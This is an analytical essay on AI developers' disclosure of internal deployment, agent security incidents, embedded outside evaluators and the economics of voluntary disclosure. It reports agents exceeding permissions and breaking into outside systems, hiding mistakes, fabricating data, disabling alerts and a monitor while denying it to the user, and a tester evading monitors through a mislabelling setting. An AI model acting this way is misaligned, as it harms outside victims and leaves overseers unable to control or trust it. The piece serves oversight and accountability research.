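| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research; the share of internal computing that goes to these models | How do the models' abilities differ from those of the public ones? |
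| Usage | The tasks they do; how long they work without human direction | What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how? |
| Safety mitigations | Attempts to fool the monitors; results of misalignment tests | What safeguards are in place? |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access | What worrying behaviour does the company look for, and what will it do if it finds any? |

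The question on human review is probably the best of the four, because the answer is a number that readers can follow from one report to the next, such as "a human expert reviews 30% of changes". A company can describe its safeguards at length without telling readers much. Companies would also find the number awkward to publish if it were falling quickly, which is a good reason to ask for it.

A developer could publish the answers in its next system card or in a separate report. The system card is more convenient, but it would cover only the internal work connected with that model, and the company would publish nothing between releases. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer a separate report, published whenever the company's internal use changes significantly and at least every 90 days.

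The first of these triggers matters most. Mythos Preview was in use inside Anthropic for 42 days before the announcement. If a company reported only every 90 days, the chance that a reporting date would fall within a random 42-day period is 42/90, or a little under half. A trigger for significant changes should prompt a report as soon as a model like Mythos Preview arrives, but only if the developer agrees that the change is significant. Delaney and colleagues would ask for a report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, which leaves the company less room to disagree.

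Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure carries risks. If a company reveals that it has moved a lot of its computing power to internal research, competitors may hurry to do the same. Details of its monitors could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade them. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend short public summaries, with the sensitive material going to regulators and trusted outside reviewers. Delaney and colleagues would also send information about insider threats to regulators in a confidential annex, because a disgruntled employee could use it as a guide if it were published.

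Another objection, which Charnock and colleagues credit to METR, is that a company may investigate less thoroughly if it must publish what it finds. Moving details into a private annex doesn't fully solve this, because they could still embarrass the company in front of regulators.

They are also rather too optimistic about honesty. They concede that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later. That is a decent argument about false statements, but the risk does less to discourage omissions, which leave no statement to hold against the company.

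In November 2026 OpenAI included a section on internal deployment in its card for GPT-6.2. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* but covered this section in two sentences. He wrote that OpenAI had been using the models internally with controls similar to those on external use. If his summary is fair, OpenAI has outlined its safeguards but hasn't disclosed how much of the training process humans review.

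### When agents reached outside systems

In 2026, several developers found that their own AI agents had got into other people's systems, mostly during training or testing. The table lists the cases with the clearest dates.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When it became public | Who revealed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents use credentials belonging to Hugging Face users | May 13 and 26 | A team saw unauthorized internet access around May 26 | August | OpenAI |
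| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | The attack on July 16; OpenAI's part in it on July 21 | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic models breach three organizations | From April | By July 30 | July 30 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents fill a German wiki | Weeks or more before it became public | Weeks before it became public, according to Reuters | By mid-September | Press reports |

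The dates for Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency's coverage of the company's announcement. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

Hugging Face disclosed the July attack publicly the same week it detected it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish, and that the company was still working out whether customers' data had been affected. The company didn't know whose agents they were. It reported the attack to law enforcement, and five days later OpenAI said its own models were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

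The dates in OpenAI's technical report on the incident indicate that OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face mostly because it didn't know its own models were responsible. It noticed suspicious activity on July 19, worked out on July 20 that its models were probably responsible, told Hugging Face the same day and told the public the day after. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, makes it sound as though OpenAI deliberately withheld the news. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* notes that when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, OpenAI got in touch to ask about its effects, evidently unaware that its own agents were behind it.

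OpenAI had warnings. Around May 26, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, made repairs, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Agents began to reach the internet again the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood how significant the agents' messages were.

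OpenAI had much of the relevant information almost eight weeks before it connected its models to the attack, but the people who could have acted on it didn't understand what they had. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts in other states were harsher in an August 3 letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, writing that OpenAI determined its products were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. The letter relied on press reports and came out before OpenAI's detailed account, but the two agree on this point.

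OpenAI confirmed its part in the German wiki incident after it was already public, and Reuters reported that the company's leadership had known for weeks and said nothing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The incident seems to have done much less damage than the one at Hugging Face, but it reflects worse on voluntary disclosure. A company can't disclose a break-in it doesn't know about, but here, if Reuters is right, OpenAI knew and chose to wait.

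The two failures need different remedies. Better monitoring might have helped in the Hugging Face case, but a deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would not have, because OpenAI went public within two days of noticing. In the wiki case, a deadline might have helped and better monitoring would not have, but someone would first have to decide that such an incident counts as reportable. The Next Web noted that the EU code OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents doesn't clearly fit either category.

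To its credit, Anthropic disclosed its own case, but at least three months passed between the first breach and the announcement. OpenAI took about as long to disclose its May incidents. They appeared in the August technical report, when the company was already explaining what happened in July, and it is unclear whether the public would have heard of them otherwise.

### How much the detailed reports make up for

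OpenAI's technical report is much better than what companies usually publish after a security failure. It gives the days on which staff missed or misjudged the warnings, including when they advised letting the test continue. OpenAI admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Most of the unflattering facts in the previous section come from OpenAI, and no outsider could have reconstructed them from Hugging Face's records. OpenAI also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and worked on a separate assessment with METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems.

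The report also shows why system cards can't be relied on to disclose incidents like this one. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it would have had no card under a system that covers only released models. An answer to the governance question on Charnock and colleagues' list would have helped. If OpenAI had published in the spring what it would do on finding agents with unauthorized internet access, the staff who found them in May might have had a rule to follow, and readers could now compare that rule with what happened.

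After the wiki incident, OpenAI wrote on X that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing misalignment incidents, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reported. OpenAI promised to publish something within weeks, and did so on September 16. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out which incidents the company will report and what each report will include. OpenAI released it with six reports on cases from the previous six months. The cases included systems that hid their mistakes, made up missing data and moved files onto the internet without the user's permission, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI’ın yapay zekaları kendi güvenlik denetimini devre dışı bıraktı*. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that the company was also introducing a new process for raising safety issues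 internally. Given what happened between May and July, the new process may matter more than the public reports.

The next disclosure was faster. On October 3, OpenAI's Sol model was repairing an evaluation system for a user who had told it not to send messages. It applied the instruction to automatic security team alerts as well, and blocked them. On October 6, an Astra model removed a monitoring system while rewriting some software, then told the user that it hadn't. OpenAI published both cases on October 20, 17 days after the first and 14 days after the second. It hadn't put either in its most serious category. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI also admitted it didn't "yet have a satisfying explanation" for the behaviour.

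These two cases are the best evidence in OpenAI's record for voluntary disclosure. Both happened inside the company, and OpenAI listed no outside victim who could have revealed them first. It could easily have waited until it had an explanation or a satisfactory fix. But two cases are not many, and OpenAI was under intense scrutiny at the time, so it would be rash to assume that it will disclose as promptly when fewer people are watching.

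No one can tell from published cases what proportion of its incidents a company discloses. Break-ins tend to become public because they have victims, but an incident confined to a company's own computers may never come out. The number of published incidents is also a bad guide to safety, because a company that monitors its agents closely and reports what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. OpenAI appears three times in the table above partly because it had serious failures and partly because it wrote so much about them. The only figure so far to compare with OpenAI's public reports comes from a lawsuit, in which California says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly.

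## Can outside evaluators make voluntary disclosures reliable?

An outside evaluator with access to OpenAI's internal records could work out what proportion of its incidents the company discloses. Few evaluators have had such access. Most test models, and the public learns little from those tests about whether the company is candid.

Outside evaluators can test a model, review whether the developer followed its own safety framework, or check whether the developer's public statements are true. A developer can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, its system card might accurately describe a model as weak at biology, even though the developer skipped a review that its framework requires.

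Testing is the most common of the three. OpenAI has supported outside tests of unreleased models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. The testers choose their own methods, but they usually work remotely, on a version of the model that the developer supplies.

METR has done much of the published work on checking developers' statements. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, it received the unredacted text, a draft of a critical internal review and written answers to questions, and it interviewed key employees. It agreed with Anthropic's assessment. METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6 and also judged whether Anthropic had good reasons for its redactions. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from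 automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers part of Anthropic's February risk report. In these reviews, METR critiqued a case that Anthropic had written, largely using evidence that Anthropic had selected. This is a good way to catch claims that conflict with the company's own documents, but a worse way to find out what the company left out.

Outsiders do the least work on compliance. In a compliance review, an independent party checks whether the company ran the tests its framework promised, ran them on schedule, and sent the results to the right people. Citing a 2025 study of such reviews by Homewood and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that employees may tell an on-site reviewer about concerns they haven't raised with management, but that hosting a reviewer takes up engineering, security, legal and management time. A published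 review might have settled the dispute over whether OpenAI followed its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, but a review can't achieve much if the framework is vague. Illinois will require annual compliance audits of large developers.

### What an evaluator can conclude from each level of access

The EU's Code of Practice tells developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what counts as appropriate. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the previous one.

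| Level | Access to the model | Information | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put questions to the model and read its answers and reasoning; use versions without refusals or filters | The developer's standing instructions to the model, the topics it left out of training, its safeguards | Whether the model has obvious dangerous abilities or weaknesses |
| 2 | Train the model further; see how likely it thinks each possible next word is | How the developer ran its own tests | A more reliable upper estimate of the model's abilities, and where its safeguards are weak |
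| 3 | Inspect and alter the model's internal workings | Full internal test reports, the contents of the training data, rules on staff access | Whether the model has hidden abilities or is holding back, and whether the developer's reported results are right |

Suppose a model gives a correct and dangerous answer to a question 1% of the time. An evaluator at level 1 who asks the question 50 times has about a 60% chance of never seeing that answer. At level 2, the evaluator can read the answer's probability directly if the answer is short. Training the model further is even more useful, because a few relevant examples may bring out an ability that ordinary questions don't.

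Access matters much more for a finding of safety than for a finding of danger, which is fairly secure at any access level because the evaluator has seen the model do something dangerous. At access level 1, a finding of safety means only that basic methods found no danger, and the evaluator may know little about the developer's own results. For example, OpenAI once simply assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings.

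Deeper access also creates risks for the developer. Someone who can see the probabilities may be able to infer the model's size and design, and someone with access to its internal workings might reconstruct part of it. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers. They also think level 2 is already "clearly within reach", but they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried level 3 on a model with private weights.

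Their levels are less distinct on time. They say level 1 evaluators have too little time to design their own tests, yet they assign at least 20 business days to both level 1 and level 2, following the EU code. Developers have often allowed much less. Outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR had 10 business days with Opus 5.5. Even the lowest level would therefore give evaluators more time than they have often had.

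However, an evaluator could have complete access to a model and still not know whether anyone at the company reads the alerts from its monitors. OpenAI's failures before the Hugging Face attack were largely of this kind.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 and covering February and March, assessed companies rather than single models. It examined whether AI agents working inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running without any human's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used those models. METR could also read the models' reasoning, and companies told it privately about some incidents.

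METR considered what the agents could do, whether they would try to do harm, and whether the companies would stop them. It used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. The agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

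When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish or appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

The companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic, posing as a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thought this would be very hard for a current model, because it has to reason in writing to do difficult tasks. If Anthropic had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming, it would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

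METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Two months after METR published the report, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents were taking part in a test, so this was not quite the scenario METR had in mind, but the break-in fits its finding that agents overstep their limits when a task is hard. METR's more reassuring finding was that agents may be unable to hide from an active investigation, but this helps only if the company follows up on warnings, which OpenAI did not do thoroughly.

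METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR published. This was less than a veto over the conclusions, but a company could make an unwelcome conclusion less convincing by refusing to let METR publish the evidence for it. METR's main findings also describe the companies as a group, so readers can't tell from them which company's monitors were worst.

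### Evaluators inside the company

The three weeks at Anthropic were the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, according to Charnock and colleagues. An embedded evaluator has access to a company's internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work, and usually sits in its offices. METR's researcher found that changing a single setting made Anthropic's system mislabel an agent's activity, which let the activity bypass monitoring. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know the company's infrastructure, so a remote tester would probably have missed it.

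The next assessment, at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, was more constrained. Evaluators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site, but they couldn't query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators permanently, whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but made no commitment.

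On September 29, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other major developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". OpenAI describes this clause as an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls. Neither description specifies who chooses the evaluator or what the evaluator may publish. Because the pledge is to use auditors "or" evaluators, a company could meet it by having an evaluator test one model, without an audit of the company itself. The accord sets no legal penalty for a company that does very little.

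Evaluators and developers soon disagreed about what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publication, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before had controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

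By mid-November, Anthropic and OpenAI both had agreements in place. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives Anthropic's terms, and OpenAI announced its programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | Host | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
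| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; restricted use of what employees say |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the company's monitors | The first phase covers only that one training run |
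| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to what the chief executives promised. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and fewer rights.

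OpenAI has invited more organizations but given them narrower tasks. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of organizations but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI cited the White House accord rather than Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He is right that the published terms do not provide employee-like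 access, although a pilot could grow into it.

None of these evaluators has been hired to say whether the company complied with its whole framework. METR's work at Anthropic could come close, because it covers the company's practices. The four assessments at OpenAI deal mostly with how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice misbehavior.

### Independence from the host

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who assesses them. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for it and has had a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture therefore seems to fail a test that a group of evaluators proposed in an open letter, which argued that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business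 with the company it assesses.

Funding evaluators separately from developers would help. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and Anthropic has discussed pilots with non-profits that would cover their own costs. Developers can also require evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and to wait before taking a job with the company or one of its competitors. But even a well-funded evaluator needs access, and a developer may not invite back one that publishes a harsh report. Banks and nuclear plants also have inspectors on site, but they can't choose a more sympathetic inspector or end the inspection.

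In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues suggest that contracts could let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes anything. This might persuade a hesitant company to take part, but the public would then see mostly the assessments that went well. Announcing an assessment at the start would partly solve this problem. Apollo has said that it will publish two reports on OpenAI, so people will notice if they never appear.

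A similar remedy for short assessments is to make them continuous. Charnock and colleagues recommend this, with detailed public reports at least every three months, because developers change their models and monitors so often that a finding can soon be out of date. The main obstacle is a shortage of qualified people. METR now works inside two competing companies, reviews risk reports and investigates incidents, and the other evaluators would struggle to replace it.

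### What evaluators can publish

Some existing contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, according to Reuters, which saw one of them. Developers have reason to fear leaks. In two security incidents in 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models and later probed its infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

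When a developer limits what evaluators can publish, the best response is to let them describe what was left out. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

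Conversations with employees come under a stricter rule. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, for example, Apollo can publish this only after establishing it independently or getting formal confirmation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it also gives OpenAI considerable control over the kind of information that evaluators go inside a company to get.

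Publishing an evaluator's findings may not change what the developer does, because under these agreements the evaluator can criticize the developer but has no evident power to stop a release or a training run. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board or a similar body, and eventually to a government if that fails. They also want the developer to publish a plan for acting on the recommendations it accepts.

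### Models that recognize a test

A model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested can mislead even an honest evaluator. According to research cited by Charnock and colleagues, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 said it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. Another model can suspect a test without saying so.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that no amount of behavioural testing can rule out a hidden bad aim, because a model that hides one throughout a test leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as those about whether a model has a particular ability. Their argument is strongest against claims that something is absent, which include many of the most reassuring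 safety claims.

Evaluators could examine the model's internal activity instead. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which simple detectors using this method caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. How reliable a flag is depends on how common deception is. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, only about one in 11 flagged responses would be deceptive. The detectors would help evaluators decide what to investigate but couldn't certify that a model was honest. Seth and Sankarapu agree that such methods aren't yet mature enough to do this alone. The methods also require access that outside evaluators have rarely had.

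Outside evaluators can also study a model before it is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, since it hoped to become an embedded evaluator. But the attack supports the conclusion, because the prototype that did most of the damage would never have had a final version to test.

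Evaluators can also read records of a model's ordinary work, where the model has fewer cues that it is being tested. Apollo plans to examine whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use. This should be better evidence than a staged scenario if OpenAI's records are reasonably complete and its monitors flag the right cases, which METR is due to examine separately.

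## Why would a company disclose what no law requires, and where does that motive fail?

Outside evaluators need a company's permission to come in, and several developers have given it without any law requiring it. Economists argue that if buyers assume the worst of a company that keeps quiet, all but the worst companies will disclose information, even when it might embarrass them. If this were always true, laws against lying would make disclosure laws unnecessary. But the argument depends on several conditions, most of which don't hold for catastrophic risks from AI.

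### Why buyers distrust silence

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and buyers can't see inside. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, but he can say nothing or say only "at least six". A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". A buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague.

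The same thing happens among competing sellers. The best one discloses because buyers would otherwise pay it only an average price. This lowers the average quality of the sellers still silent, so the next best discloses too, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this unravelling. Grossman showed that it happens even with a monopolist who will never see the customer again. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can hide facts but can't misreport them.

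If this reasoning applies to AI, a developer with reassuring results on a biology test would publish them, and readers would suspect any developer that didn't. Developers with middling results would then publish them so that readers wouldn't assume theirs were the worst.

### What the argument assumes

Grossman assumes that statements about quality are easy to make and easy to check. This is true of a diamond's weight, but not of a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, since nobody can say exactly what "best" means. System cards contain both kinds of statement. Outsiders can roughly check a score on a public benchmark, but Anthropic's claim that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" is more like the doctor's claim.

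Grossman suggests a warranty where quality is hard to describe. A carmaker may be unable to explain how well it builds its cars, but it can promise to pay if one breaks down, and buyers will distrust a maker that offers less than full coverage. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate its customers for lost data. It couldn't credibly offer to pay for a pandemic, because the damage would far exceed its assets and most of the victims would have no contract with it.

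The motive to disclose also depends on buyers knowing what information the seller has. The buyer of apples knows that the seller has counted them, but a reader of a system card often can't tell whether the developer ran a particular test. A missing result could mean that the model did badly or that nobody tested it. If readers give developers the benefit of the doubt, a developer can withhold a bad result and be mistaken for one that never ran the test.

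Even readers who know which tests exist have limited time, so publishing everything in a very long document helps only if somebody reads it. Milgrom shows that if a buyer can absorb only a few of the seller's facts, the seller will report the most favourable ones. A careful buyer allows for this by assuming that every missing fact is no better than the worst one reported. But if a developer runs 20 tests and highlights the best three, readers can make this allowance only if they know about the other 17. Readers who think there were only three will be misled.

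Grossman's model contains only sellers and buyers. Its most important assumption is that buyers pay for quality because they benefit from it, but many of the people a dangerous AI model might harm are not its customers.

### An illustration with numbers

In an invented example, firms' safety levels, *q*, are spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and each firm knows only its own. Disclosing that level costs a firm *c*. Customers pay for only a share *a* of safety, so they would pay *aq* for a product they knew to have safety *q*.

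A firm that discloses earns *aq* − *c*. A silent firm earns *a* times the average safety of all the silent firms, because customers can't tell them apart. If every firm below some cut-off *q*\* is silent, that average is *q*\*/2. A firm exactly at the cut-off earns the same either way:

*aq*\* − *c* = *aq*\*/2, and therefore *q*\* = 2*c*/*a*

Because safety levels are evenly spread, the cut-off is also the share of firms that stay silent. The table shows the results for *c* = 0.1.

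| Share of safety that customers pay for (*a*) | Firms that stay silent | Average safety of the silent firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 0.40 |
| 0.2 or less | All of them | 0.50 |

In the first row, unravelling nearly finishes. If every firm started out silent, customers would assume a safety level of 0.5, and any firm above 0.6 would gain by disclosing. The average among the silent firms would then fall to 0.3, so firms above 0.4 would disclose too, and so on until the cut-off approached 0.2.

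In the third row, unravelling stops almost immediately. Customers assume a silent firm has a safety level of 0.4. A firm at 0.7 is much safer than that, but disclosing its level would raise its price by only 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, and disclosure costs 0.1. So a fairly safe firm stays silent, and customers can't distinguish it from a dangerous one. Silent firms also have no reason to improve, since one that raised its safety from 0.3 to 0.6 would earn nothing extra.

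Harm to people who aren't customers lowers *a*. Suppose a flaw in a model causes $100 of expected damage, $25 of it to the customer and $75 to strangers. A customer who considers only their own losses will pay at most $25 extra for a model without the flaw, so *a* is 0.25. If someone used the model to start a pandemic, any one customer would suffer only a tiny part of the harm. Customers may pay more than their own losses would justify because they care about other people or fear bad publicity, but they are unlikely to pay anything close to the full value of preventing a catastrophe.

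Besides the cost of writing a report, *c* includes the risk of revealing something useful to competitors, attackers or people who want to sue the developer. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) lists litigation among the reasons economists have given for silence, along with companies' fear that if they disclose today, they will have to keep disclosing. This second reason probably matters for AI developers, since readers will notice if a test disappears from the next system card.

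A disclosure law would force disclosure in this example, but it wouldn't change *a*. Customers would learn how safe every product was and still pay for only a quarter of that safety. The information would make firms safer only if it also reached people who can act on behalf of everyone else, such as regulators, courts and journalists.

### Restaurants with and without a choice

Restaurant hygiene is a convenient test of the theory because inspectors verify the information and diners are the ones who get ill. Los Angeles County introduced grade cards in January 1998, after a television report used hidden cameras in kitchens. Inspectors gave every restaurant a card, with an A for scores of 90 or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card, while others let owners decide until the city adopted the requirement.

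In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie used this difference to compare compulsory and voluntary disclosure. They matched three years of inspections with revenue from tax records for 13,544 restaurants.

| Change after grade cards | Display compulsory | Display voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Average inspection score | +4.40 points (5.3%) | +3.25 points (3.9%) |
| Revenue of A restaurants | +5.7% | +3.3% |
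| Revenue of B restaurants | +0.7% | Not clearly different from an A |
| Revenue of C restaurants | −1% | Not clearly different from an A |

Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene, just as a silent firm in the illustration gains nothing from improving. Once display became compulsory, better hygiene brought in more revenue. Hygiene scores rose almost as much in cities where display was voluntary, which seems to support the unravelling argument. But Jin and Leslie warn against reading much into this, since restaurants in those cities may have been preparing for a compulsory rule.

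The revenue figures suggest that diners in those cities weren't very suspicious of a restaurant without a card. Jin and Leslie attribute this to news coverage, which concentrated on the compulsory rule, so many people didn't know that display was optional in some places. Those diners had little reason to think a restaurant was hiding anything.

Maricopa County in Arizona tried a fully voluntary system of restaurant grades in 2011. Before each inspection, the inspector asked the manager whether the restaurant wanted a grade on the county's website. Posting a grade cost nothing, and the detailed results went online either way, so Bederson and colleagues thought the conditions were close to the theory's. Yet restaurants accepted a grade for only 58% of inspections. Of those that declined, 49% would have received an A.

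A diner who assumed the worst of the silent restaurants would have been badly wrong about half of them. Some may have stayed silent because a manager was absent or because they worried about a bad result. But among A-grade restaurants, those with better past inspections and better online reviews were less likely to take part. Bederson and colleagues conclude that the best restaurants used silence to show that they didn't need a grade. Research cited by CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) found a similar pattern among business schools, where top schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely.

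Unravelling was also incomplete for salad dressings. Before a 1990 law required nutrition labels in the United States, many low-fat dressings had them, but most of the fattier ones did not. The unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat content, so shoppers who avoided them all would have treated moderately fatty and very fatty products alike.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes two older disclosure laws. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires public companies to file audited accounts every year, and a 1986 law created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of pollution from industrial sites. Investors who read accounts are risking money they put into the company, while the neighbours of a chemical plant bear the risk of its pollution but seldom buy its products. Bederson and colleagues list both fields among those in which voluntary disclosure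 was incomplete, and add that disclosure typically doesn't become complete until a government requires it or threatens to. Companies can therefore withhold information even when the people at risk are the ones paying. The Inventory is the closer precedent for catastrophic AI risk, because it serves people whom companies have little commercial reason to inform.

### How compulsory disclosure can fail

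Los Angeles became the favourite example of a successful disclosure law largely because Jin and Leslie also found that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20% after the grade cards arrived. This helped their argument too, because more lenient inspectors could have raised inspection scores but wouldn't have kept people out of hospital.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) expanded the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that the result did not hold up. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before 1998, and admissions were already falling from their peak when the cards were introduced. The original method also detected nearly the same "effect" in other Southern Californian counties, which hadn't changed their grading. By then, the 20% figure had come up in 61% of the public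 debates on restaurant grading that Ho and colleagues identified.

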